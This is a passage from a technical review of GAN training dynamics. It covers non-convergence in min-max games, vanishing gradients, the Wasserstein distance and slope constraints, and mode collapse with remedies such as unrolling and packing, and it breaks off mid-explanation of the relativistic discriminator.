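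Extragradient steps solve xy exactly, but they don't escape this loop once the steps are small. Near the origin, a step of size h shrinks the squared distance to the origin by a fraction of about h², while the added term increases it by a fraction of about hε, so the iterates move outwards once h falls below ε. Hsieh and colleagues proved that descent-ascent, extragradient, optimistic steps and their alternating versions all converge to such an attractor with high probability if they start near it. The theorem allows for noisy gradients but assumes shrinking step sizes, bounded gradients that change smoothly, and updates that don't point outwards far from the origin. In a second polynomial game, a stable solution exists, but an unstable loop around it turns back almost every path that approaches. Adam, the usual optimiser for GANs, also failed on both games in their simulations.

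Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can avoid these failures in every game if it stops only at stationary points and almost never at a strict maximum, where both players could improve by moving in any direction. The proof uses a two-player game with smooth losses that grow to infinity far from the origin, and whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. For any algorithm that meets both conditions, either its losses grow without bound in this game or it keeps moving forever. A single loss of this shape always has a minimum, so the problem has no counterpart in ordinary training.

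Adding a good solution does not restore the guarantee. Letcher changes the game only inside a tiny disc around the origin, making the stationary point a strict minimum for both players. For a given random initialisation, he can make the disc small enough that training misses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Neither paper establishes whether large GANs behave this way, and Hsieh and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that spurious attractors are the main cause of GAN failures. Both papers' examples are best read as showing limits on what anyone can prove about all smooth games.

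### How long a search for a stationary point can take

A convergence guarantee could also be useless because convergence takes too long. In minimisation, each gradient step lowers the loss by some minimum amount unless the gradient is already small. A bounded loss can fall only so far, which limits the number of steps needed to reach a small gradient. This argument doesn't carry over to two players, because they have no shared quantity that must keep falling.

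Daskalakis and colleagues proved this difference formally. They looked for pairs from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a short distance. If the distance is short enough, such a pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions certainly exist but for which nobody knows a generally fast method; it includes computing Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player games. They also proved that an algorithm using only values and gradients may need exponentially many of them. Their proof relied on joint constraints, under which one player's choice restricts the other's. That is a serious limitation, because limits on a GAN's weights normally apply to each network separately. Joint constraints by themselves add considerable difficulty. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows PPAD-hardness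 even for bilinear objectives.

Two papers from 2026 removed the limitation. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved PPAD-hardness when each parameter can range independently from 0 to 1. A few months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved the exponential lower bound for the same setting, without any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

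Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the difficulty arises even with quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result independently. The two worked examples above are also quadratic, but the hard cases are hard because of their number of variables. General smooth objectives cause some difficulty even with one parameter per player. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that deterministic algorithms then need at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations to reach accuracy ε, so each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the minimum by about three.

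These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every smooth game, but they rely on objectives built to be hard, so they don't show that any particular GAN is hard to train. Slower convergence can still be guaranteed under extra assumptions. The method in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) uses gradients and comparisons that detect when the maximiser is not at a local maximum. It converges with probability 1 to a local minimax point, provided every stationary point is nondegenerate and at least one minimax point of a well-behaved type exists. Letcher's game fails the second condition.

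### Where trained GANs end up

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured the end points of training directly. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. At the best-performing parameters, they tested for stability by computing the largest eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian, and for a Nash point by computing those of each player's matrix of second derivatives.

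The gradients were small and most of the end points appeared stable, with clear signs of rotation around them. But in every case the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum, and it still produced good samples. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a still saddle, but a fast enough rotation keeps it in the middle, and physicists trap ions in a similar way. In a GAN, the discriminator's updates keep turning the generator's loss surface.

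The evidence that the end points of training are not Nash points is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative eigenvalue in the Hessian of a player's own loss rules out a local Nash point, whereas stability requires the right sign for every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, and the computation covered only the largest. At least one end point was measurably unstable, yet its samples were about as good as those from stable ones.

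A leader-follower solution, or minimax point, can be a saddle for the generator, so GANs may be finding minimax points instead. Farnia and Ozdaglar offer some support. In their frozen-discriminator experiment, further generator training had ruined the pictures. The objective and the pictures barely changed when they instead let the discriminator take 50 steps before each generator update, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. When they trained GANs with this kind of look-ahead from the beginning, image-quality scores on CIFAR-10 rose, for example from 5.62 to 6.12. However, the look-ahead used 20 discriminator steps per generator step instead of 5, so some of the gain may come from a better-trained discriminator.

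The measurements on CIFAR-10 don't fit even the weaker definition, which requires the follower, here the discriminator, to be at its own optimum. With the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point. So a generator can do well on these image scores without either kind of equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium is therefore a poor stopping rule for GANs. A test that freezes the discriminator and looks for improvements to the generator would reject generators that work well, and the duality gap cannot reach zero in a game that has no equilibrium. Even where an equilibrium exists, it may be undesirable, because a generator that exactly matches a finite training set has memorised it. A better test is to freeze the generator, train a new discriminator against it, and measure how well that discriminator distinguishes generated samples from real data that neither network has seen.

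## When the discriminator wins: vanishing and unreliable gradients

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran a test much like this on DCGAN, a widely used convolutional GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, and its loss fell towards zero. This happened even when the generator had been trained for 25 passes and its pictures were remarkably good.

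The lowest loss a discriminator can reach is 2 log 2 − 2·JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between real and generated pictures, so a loss near zero means that this distance is near its maximum. In practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator approaches its best response, although in theory training the discriminator this fully should help the generator.

### Thin sheets and perfect discriminators

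A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels produces points in a space of 12,288 dimensions, but those points lie on a sheet of at most 100 dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for the usual kinds of network. Photographs also lie on a thin sheet. Two such sheets may cross, but they almost never coincide over any area, just as two curves on a page normally meet only at isolated points. If the curves do run together for a stretch, the slightest random shift separates them there. The chance that a picture drawn at random from either sheet lies exactly on the crossing is zero.

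A discriminator can therefore output 1 on almost all of the real sheet and 0 on almost all of the generated one, and stay constant in a small region around almost every sample. Where the output is constant, its gradient is zero, so the generator learns nothing from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is exactly log 2 however close the sheets are, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

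A trained network only approximates this perfect discriminator. Suppose its combined error in output and slope is below ε everywhere. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the generator's gradient under the original loss is then smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. They also measured the gradient in the DCGAN experiment while the new discriminator trained. It shrank by up to five orders of magnitude in 4,000 discriminator updates. With the original loss, then, a briefly trained discriminator gives an inaccurate gradient and a well-trained one gives hardly any.

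### The non-saturating loss

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, which leaves log(1 − D) almost flat. They suggested that the generator minimise −log D instead, which is called the non-saturating loss.

The two losses differ in their slope with respect to the logit d, the number that the discriminator converts into a probability by D = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The slope has size D for the original loss and 1 − D for the non-saturating loss.

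| Logit | Probability of "real" | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |

At a discriminator logit of −5, the gradient of the non-saturating loss is about 148 times larger than that of the original loss. The original loss gives the most weight to samples that the discriminator already classifies as real, while the non-saturating loss gives the most weight to those it classifies as fake.

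The gradient that reaches the generator is this number multiplied by the slope of the logit at the sample, and the new loss doesn't change that slope. For two bell curves of equal width, the best logit is a straight line, so its slope doesn't vanish however far apart the curves are. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) shows that the non-saturating loss then gives a strong gradient even where the discriminator's probability is almost flat. If the real and generated data lie on thin sheets that don't overlap, the logit may not have such a slope.

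In that case the new loss amplifies errors. The gradient of −log D is the slope of D divided by D. Near a perfect discriminator, both the slope and D should be zero on generated samples, so their ratio depends entirely on the network's errors. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if these errors are independent random noise, the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance. Averaging over a larger batch doesn't help, because an average of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy.

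The assumption is unrealistic. Arjovsky and Bottou themselves call the independence too strong, and their symmetric noise would push some probabilities below zero. But their measurements are consistent with the result. As the new discriminator trained, the gradients of −log D grew quickly and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged. Updates based on these gradients made the pictures noticeably worse.

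The non-saturating loss also changes what the generator is minimising. Against the best discriminator, Arjovsky and Bottou showed, its gradient is that of

KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 · JS(p_data, p_g)

They thought the minus sign looked like a fault because it seems to push the two distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that the whole expression equals 2 · KL(m‖p_data), where m is again the even mixture of the two distributions. This is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the minus sign is not a fault.

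The non-saturating objective penalizes missing variety far less than unrealistic samples. Suppose one generator reproduces half of the data perfectly and never produces the rest, while another covers all the data but half of its samples are unlike anything in the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 for both, but the non-saturating objective is 0.26 for the first and infinite for the second.

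Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that both losses lead to the same end point, which is true if the generator can match the data. Shannon and colleagues tested a case where it can't by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. The losses led to different solutions, each close to the minimum of its own objective. These results assume that the real and generated distributions overlap. When they lie on disjoint sheets, the non-saturating objective is infinite, and the generator gets a useful gradient only because the discriminator is smoother than the perfect one.

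### Two parallel lines and the Wasserstein distance

*Wasserstein GAN* replaces the Jensen–Shannon distance. In its main example, the real data is spread evenly along a vertical line segment of length 1 at x = 0. The generator produces an identical segment at x = θ, where θ is its only parameter. Unless θ is 0, the segments share no points, so the Jensen–Shannon distance is log 2 whether θ is 1 or 0.01. At θ = 0 it drops to zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at θ = 0, so gradient descent can't move the generator toward the data.

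The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here every point moves sideways by |θ|, so the distance is |θ|. It falls steadily as the segments approach each other, with a slope of size 1 everywhere except at θ = 0.

Finding the cheapest way to move everything is impractical for images, but the same distance has a second formula:

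W(p_data, p_g) = the largest value of E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)]

over all functions f that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for every pair of points. This limit on the slope is the Lipschitz constraint, and such functions are called 1-Lipschitz. Without the limit, f could separate the two sets by an arbitrarily large score and the maximum would be infinite. With it, two points can have very different scores only if they are far apart.

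A WGAN's discriminator, usually called a critic, is a network trained to be this f. It outputs an unrestricted score rather than a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the best critic for a version of the example with single points, and the same critic works for the segments. If θ is positive, the best critic is f = −x, which scores 0 on real samples and −θ on generated ones. The difference between these scores is θ, which equals the Wasserstein distance, and the critic has the same slope wherever the generator is.

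As a result, training the discriminator further makes the generator's gradient more reliable, not less. *Wasserstein GAN* therefore recommends training the critic as fully as possible, and its experiments use five critic updates per generator update. The critic's estimate of the distance fell as the pictures improved, and stayed constant in a run that failed. The estimate includes an unknown scale factor that depends on the critic's architecture, so it can't be used to compare GANs with different critics. Training was also sometimes unstable with high learning rates or with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

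Fedus and colleagues tested whether ordinary GANs fail on the parallel lines. With the non-saturating loss and five discriminator updates per generator update, the generator's line moved onto the data. A perfect discriminator would have been flat around both lines, but theirs was a small network trained on samples, and it evidently still sloped between them. The fit was worse in higher dimensions, and worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. Their result is consistent with the theorem about vanishing gradients, which applies to the original loss and a nearly perfect discriminator. But it shows that a GAN can learn even when the Jensen–Shannon distance is maximal.

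### Three ways to limit the slope

The original WGAN enforces the constraint by weight clipping. After each update, any critic weight that falls outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 is set to the nearest limit. This keeps the critic's slope below some bound, though not necessarily 1. *Wasserstein GAN* calls clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. A wide range slows the critic's training because the weights take a long time to reach the limits, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in a deep network.

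In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) clipped the weights of a 12-layer critic at limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found that gradients either vanished or exploded, shrinking or growing exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed most weights to one end of the allowed range or the other. The resulting critics were too simple and missed much of the shape of even two-dimensional data.

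Their alternative, WGAN-GP, adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ is the critic's steepness there, and λ is 10. The target is 1 because the best critic has exactly that slope along the lines joining each generated point to the real point it should move to. (This target is also why WGAN-GP never settles on the Dirac-GAN.)

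Gulrajani and colleagues compared WGAN-GP with a standard GAN on 200 randomly chosen architectures, using small ImageNet pictures. They counted a run as successful if it scored above 5 on the Inception score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied the pictures are. WGAN-GP succeeded with 189 architectures and the standard GAN with 42. They say they designed this set of architectures to show where their method works, so the counts don't estimate its general advantage. WGAN-GP is also slower because it has to differentiate a gradient.

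Spectral normalisation limits the slope by construction. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any input. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato et al., 2018) divides each weight matrix in the discriminator by this value, so a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 becomes one with 1, 0.5 and 0.25. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs. If the activation functions between layers don't increase it either, which is true of the common ones, neither can the whole network. This limit applies everywhere, whereas WGAN-GP checks the slope only between current samples, which move as the generator learns.

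Spectral normalisation adds little computation, because one quick step per update is enough to estimate the largest singular value. Miyato and colleagues tried six optimiser settings on two image datasets. Spectral normalisation was fairly robust across them, while WGAN-GP failed at a learning rate of 0.001, ten times its usual value. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the best Inception score was 7.42 with spectral normalisation and 6.93 with a gradient penalty.

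Neither of those runs used the Wasserstein loss, so limiting the slope helps for reasons that don't depend on the Wasserstein distance. Fedus and colleagues reached the same conclusion about gradient penalties, which also made non-saturating GANs more reliable. The parallel-lines example suggests why. If an ordinary discriminator's logit can't be steeper than 1 and the lines are 1 apart, its best logits are 0.5 on real samples and −0.5 on generated ones. It then gives generated samples a 0.38 probability of being real, and the original loss has a gradient of 0.38 instead of almost zero. If the lines are 10 apart, the logits are 5 and −5 and the gradient falls to 0.0067. The slope limit therefore prevents vanishing gradients when the lines are close together, but the non-saturating loss is still useful when they are far apart.

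### Balancing the two players

Practitioners also control how close the discriminator gets to its best response before the next generator update. They can change the number of discriminator updates per generator update, give the two networks different learning rates, add noise to the samples, or pause training for whichever network is ahead.

The number of discriminator updates and the discriminator's learning rate are partly interchangeable. With small steps, five updates have about the same effect as one at five times the learning rate. The single update takes less compute but is more likely to overshoot. The convergence argument in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) requires the discriminator to converge to a minimum for any fixed generator, so its learning rate has to be high enough to keep it near that minimum as the generator changes.

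The best ratio of discriminator updates to generator updates depends on the loss and on any limit on the discriminator's slope. When Fedus and colleagues tested GANs on three image datasets, WGAN-GP produced worse pictures with one critic update per generator update than with five. Non-saturating GANs with a gradient penalty needed only one and did about as well, so they trained much faster.

Instance noise, which can also damp the circling described earlier, helps here by making the thin sheets overlap. If the parallel lines are 1 apart and both sets of samples get normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient of the original loss against the best discriminator is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient is below 0.0001 because the lines are still almost separate. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 0.005 because the noise hides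 the difference between them. Arjovsky and Bottou recommend reducing the noise gradually during training, and warn that the generator's gradient must pass through noisy samples. Otherwise the generator can exploit the discriminator's errors on the generator's own thin sheet, which the discriminator's training does not correct. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, adds that the results become very sensitive to the kind of noise.

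Pausing usually means skipping the discriminator's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold, a rule that some work with language-model judges also uses. For GANs, accuracy is a poor guide. The slope-limited discriminator in the example and a perfect discriminator with no gradient both classify every sample correctly, so an accuracy threshold would pause both, even though the first gives the generator a good signal. The size of the logits distinguishes the two cases.

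If the discriminator is too weak, the generator trains on feedback that is out of date or misses its faults. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long without discriminator updates may turn many different noise inputs into the same sample. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* proves that, in a simple model, training converges if the discriminator is optimal at every step. In the same model, updating the discriminator with ordinary gradient steps instead leads to instability and mode collapse.

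This seems to contradict the finding that better discriminators give worse gradients. Shannon and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that the best discriminator always gives the exact gradient of the underlying distance, so the gradient is weak only where that distance is nearly flat. Training the discriminator more therefore helps when the distributions overlap, or when they don't overlap but the distance still has a slope.

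Extra updates can't make up for a discriminator that is too small. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) cites a theoretical result that a discriminator of limited capacity can't distinguish the full data distribution from a small subset of it. A generator that produces only that subset may then receive no gradient towards the rest of the data, however well the two networks are balanced.

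## Mode collapse: why the generator loses variety

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only some of the kinds of output found in its training data. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, which in practice usually means a recognisable kind of output, such as one of the ten handwritten digits. Goodfellow wrote that complete collapse, where the generator turns every noise input into the same sample, is rare, while partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, many of the pictures may share the same colours and textures or show the same dog from different angles. Language models trained to attack other models can also lose variety, as a later section describes.

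Mode collapse covers two different faults. A generator trained on animal pictures may never produce a lizard, or it may produce lizards that all look alike. Counting the kinds of animal in its output would reveal only the first fault. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan et al., 2017) proposes a definition that doesn't need a list of kinds. A generator has (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of outputs has probability at least δ in the data but at most ε under the generator, with ε < δ. For the first fault, the set can be all lizards. For the second, it can be all lizards except the one that the generator keeps producing.

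### The best response to a fixed discriminator

As the first section explained, the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards that output. Each sample's gradient depends only on its own score, not on the other samples. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes the result as all outputs "race toward a single point".

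Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the generator produces only A. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 on A and 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 on B. B has the higher score, so the generator's best response is to produce only B. The best discriminator then outputs 1 on A and 1/3 on B, and the generator switches back to A. Every sample in this cycle is realistic, but the generator always misses half of the data.

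Smaller changes to the generator would work better. If the generator produces A with probability 0.6, the best discriminator outputs 0.45 on A and 0.56 on B. The higher output on B pushes the generator towards B, and a slight shift in that direction brings it closer to an even split. The cycle arises because the generator moves too far before the discriminator responds.

Goodfellow traces mode collapse to the order of the minimum and the maximum. The generator is meant to choose first, minimising the value that V takes after the discriminator's best response. In the example, a generator that produces only A then gets V = −0.955, while an even split gets −1.386, so the even split is better. If the discriminator chooses first, its best choice is ½ on both outcomes, and producing only A is then as good as an even split. Gradient descent-ascent doesn't impose either order, but Goodfellow observed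 that it often behaves as if the discriminator chose first.

He also doubted that the Jensen–Shannon distance causes mode collapse. GANs that approximately minimise KL(p_data‖p_g) collapse too, even though this quantity is infinite when the generator misses any part of the data.

### Unrolled GANs

Metz and colleagues train the generator to account for how the discriminator will respond. Before each generator update, they simulate K gradient steps of the discriminator. They then compute the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator and backpropagate through all K steps. If the samples crowd onto one point, the simulated discriminator lowers that point's score, so the generator gains less from crowding. After the generator's update, the real discriminator takes an ordinary step.

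Metz and colleagues first tested the method on eight narrow bell curves spaced evenly around a circle. An ordinary GAN produced one cluster at a time and moved around the circle without settling. With 10 simulated steps (K = 10), the generator covered all eight clusters and converged. The researchers also compared the full method with a simpler version that used the simulated discriminator but didn't trace the gradient through its steps. The two did equally well when the discriminator kept up with the generator. When the generator made five updates for each discriminator update, the full method needed 5 simulated steps and the simpler one needed 10. Unrolling therefore addresses collapse caused by an out-of-date discriminator.

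To count missing kinds on a larger scale, they placed three random handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 31 combinations without unrolling and 327 with 10 unrolling steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the average rose from 628 to 817. Reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 without unrolling, so the experiment mainly shows that unrolling helps weak discriminators.

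Variety within each kind improved less consistently. Metz and colleagues gave each digit a random colour and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the real and generated colours. For their largest networks, the distance fell from 0.034 to 0.025 with K = 10, but rose to 0.050 with K = 1. For the smallest networks, K = 10 made no real difference. The lack of colour variety was almost invisible.

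"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" compares GANs trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with K = 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps, where K = 0 is the ordinary GAN. For each training image, a search found the noise input with which each generator best reproduced it. The ordinary GAN gave the closest match for 0.63% of the images and the GAN with K = 10 for 61%, although samples from all four looked equally good. The computation needed for each training step grows linearly with K.

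### Collapse that a limited discriminator cannot detect

Looking ahead is no help if the discriminator is too small to detect the missing variety, a limit mentioned in the previous section. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how many distinct images are enough to satisfy such a discriminator. Suppose a generator produces only m images, drawn at random from the true distribution. If the discriminator has p parameters and m is at least of the order of

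p · log(p/ε) / ε²

then, with high probability, no setting of those parameters separates the generator from the full distribution by more than ε. (The exact bound also depends on the range and smoothness of the objective and on how quickly the discriminator's output changes with its parameters.)

The proof starts with one fixed discriminator, whose average score on m random images is close to its average on the whole distribution. The chance that the two averages differ by more than ε shrinks exponentially with mε². The number of meaningfully different functions that a discriminator with p parameters can represent is roughly exponential in p log(p/ε). Once mε² is sufficiently larger than p log(p/ε), it is very unlikely that any of these functions has a large error. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

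Arora and colleagues also proved that a generator with little variety can be part of an approximate equilibrium, so the lack of variety can persist without any cycling. If individual generators can come close to producing any single point, an even mixture of about p log(p/ε)/ε² of them can be paired with a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere, and neither side can gain more than about ε by changing. A single, larger network can replace the mixture. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* describes a later theorem that extends the problem to BiGANs, which add an encoder that maps images back to noise.

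The theorem permits fairly mild collapse. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, before including the logarithm and the constants. A generator stuck on one digit produces far fewer distinct images, and an ordinary discriminator could detect this. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches these equilibria.

### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test of how many distinct images a trained generator produces. It uses the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator produces N images with equal probability, a batch of about √N is likely to contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang drew a batch, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches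 of size s contain a duplicate at least half the time, the generator produces roughly s² distinct images.

A DCGAN trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, produced duplicate faces in batches of about 400. This suggests that it could generate about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. ALI, a design closely related to the BiGAN, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates, which suggests a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces differed from their nearest neighbours in the training set, so the generators had not simply memorised it.

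Variety also differed between classes, which counting the classes generated would not reveal. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels, duplicates appeared in batches of 500 aeroplanes but only 50 cars or frogs. These batch sizes imply roughly 250,000 distinct images of aeroplanes and 2,500 each of cars and frogs.

The test can't distinguish a small set of images from a large but very uneven one. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, no matter how varied its other images were. Arora and Zhang also consider such unevenness a failure. The program may also miss some duplicates, which would make the estimate too high.

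The estimate of 160,000 is far below the 100 million in the example above, so the theorem alone probably does not explain such a low figure. As the theorem would suggest, Arora and Zhang found that variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, though it then levelled off. But when Lin and colleagues repeated the test with batches of 1,024 faces, the share of batches with duplicates was 100%, 42%, 86% and 65% for successively larger discriminators. They used only 20 batches for each size, so the effect of discriminator size remains uncertain.

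Arora and colleagues proposed training a small mixture of generators and discriminators. On CIFAR-10, using five of each raised the Inception score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN of about the same total size scored 7.34. In Arora and Zhang's test, however, a three-part mixture trained on faces produced duplicates at the same batch size as an ordinary DCGAN.

### Discriminator forgetting

The two-outcome cycle can occur even when the discriminator is correct. Once the generator has moved from A to B, it no longer produces any A's, so 1 is the correct output for A. But with that output, the discriminator no longer penalizes a return to A. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned from an old one. Each change in the generator gives the discriminator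 a new classification task, and ordinary updates use only the current samples.

In an experiment on a ring of eight clusters, the discriminator gave higher scores to points further from the current samples, whether or not those points were real. Nearly all generated samples therefore had gradients in the same direction and moved together instead of spreading out. At iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified the samples generated at iteration 3,000 as real. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of old generated images kept changing throughout training.

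A replay buffer addresses forgetting by storing earlier outputs and mixing them into training. In a Dirac-GAN with a more flexible discriminator, Thanh-Tung and Tran added one old generated sample on the opposite side of the real point from the current one. The discriminator's score then peaked at the real point instead of sloping past it, and the oscillation shrank to small fluctuations. They warn that images would need a very large buffer, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

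Replay can stop a cycle without restoring variety. In the two-outcome example, suppose the generator produces only A, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of new A's and stored B's. The discriminator's best output is then ½ for both, so the generator gains nothing by switching to B or by producing a mixture.

Another remedy is to keep old discriminators and train the generator against groups of them. Metz and colleagues tried this and saw no visible gain in stability, and wider gaps between the saved versions made training less stable. They argue that each old discriminator is accurate only where it was trained, and once it is frozen, nothing corrects the errors that the generator exploits.

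Other methods preserve old information without storing samples. Momentum carries earlier gradients into the current update. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) adapts techniques for preventing forgetting and reports better results with little extra computation. Zero-centred gradient penalties help to make real samples local peaks of the discriminator's score, wherever the generated samples are. With such a penalty, the discriminator in Thanh-Tung and Tran's digit experiment kept scoring old generated images below ½.

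They also proposed giving real samples more weight in the discriminator's loss. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 10 raised the average Inception score from 2.05 to 3.38 over ten runs. Other DCGANs score about 6 or 7 on this dataset, so the result shows that the change can help a poor set-up but is only weak evidence that it would help a good one.

### Showing the discriminator several samples at once

A discriminator that receives one image at a time can't directly detect that a batch lacks variety. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* introduced minibatch discrimination, which measures how similar each sample is to the others in its batch and gives the discriminator this information. If a generator's samples are unusually alike, the discriminator can use their similarity to help identify them as generated.

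Goodfellow reported good results but warned that small changes to the similarity measure could greatly reduce performance. Lin and colleagues also found the method unreliable. On a grid of 25 clusters, it raised the average number the generator found from 17.3 to 23.8, but on a ring of eight, it lowered the number from 6.3 to 4.3. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) uses a simpler version with no learned parameters. This version measures how much each feature varies across the batch and adds a summary of this variation to the discriminator's features.

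Lin and colleagues' method, packing, joins several independent samples, all real or all generated, into one input, and the discriminator scores the whole pack. To see why this helps, suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator never produces anything below 0.2 and covers the rest evenly. Another covers the whole range but produces values in the lower half with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, meaning that 0.2 is the largest difference in the probability of any set of outputs. With pairs of samples, the distance rises to 0.36 for the first generator but only 0.24 for the second. With packs of four, it rises to 0.59 for the first and 0.34 for the second.

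Packing therefore penalizes the generator more for missing regions than for a mild imbalance. Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a perfect discriminator and the total variation distance. Standard GANs use a different distance, so the proof does not cover them exactly.

In the test with 1,000 digit combinations, a DCGAN produced 79 on average, while versions with packs of two, three or four produced all 1,000 in each of ten trials. Packs of four increased the discriminator's parameter count by only about 0.3%. With the smallest discriminator from the unrolling experiment, packs of four raised the number of combinations from 79 to 667. That is about twice as many as unrolling produced with K = 10, but Lin and colleagues trained for five times as long as Metz and colleagues, so the comparison with Lin and colleagues' own unpacked GAN is fairer.

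Packing samples in pairs also reduced duplicate faces. With the second-smallest discriminator, the share of batches containing duplicates fell from 42% to zero. The discriminator was probably responding to broader similarities between faces, because if a generator makes 160,000 equally likely faces, exact repeats within a pair are far too rare to explain the drop. On the grid of clusters, packing did not make individual samples more realistic, and the share of high-quality points fell slightly.

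### Stuck on one mode, and the paired loss

A collapsed generator may also stay where it is. The two-outcome cycle assumes that the generator can jump from A to B, but a gradient step moves a sample only a short distance, and there may be no realistic images in between. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, studied this with two real points, A and B, and two generated points that can move freely. The table gives the loss that the generator tries to lower, computed against the best discriminator. The two losses have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

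| Position of the generated points | Original loss, V | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| One at A, one at B | −1.386 | −0.693 |
| Both at A | −0.955 | −0.347 |
| One at A, one away from the data | −0.693 | −0.347 |
| Both away from the data | 0 | 0 |

With the original loss, moving a point from A to B first raises the loss from −0.955 to −0.693, so the collapsed state is a local minimum. Sun and colleagues proved that with n real and n generated points there are nⁿ − n! such minima, or almost ten billion for n = 10. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) gives a related result for a model where each generated point responds to at most one real point. Depending on the conditions, training in that model can converge to a good solution, settle into approximate mode collapse or diverge.

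The paired loss removes the barrier by comparing samples instead of judging each one separately. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) introduced the idea. For a real sample x and a generated sample y, the discriminator computes

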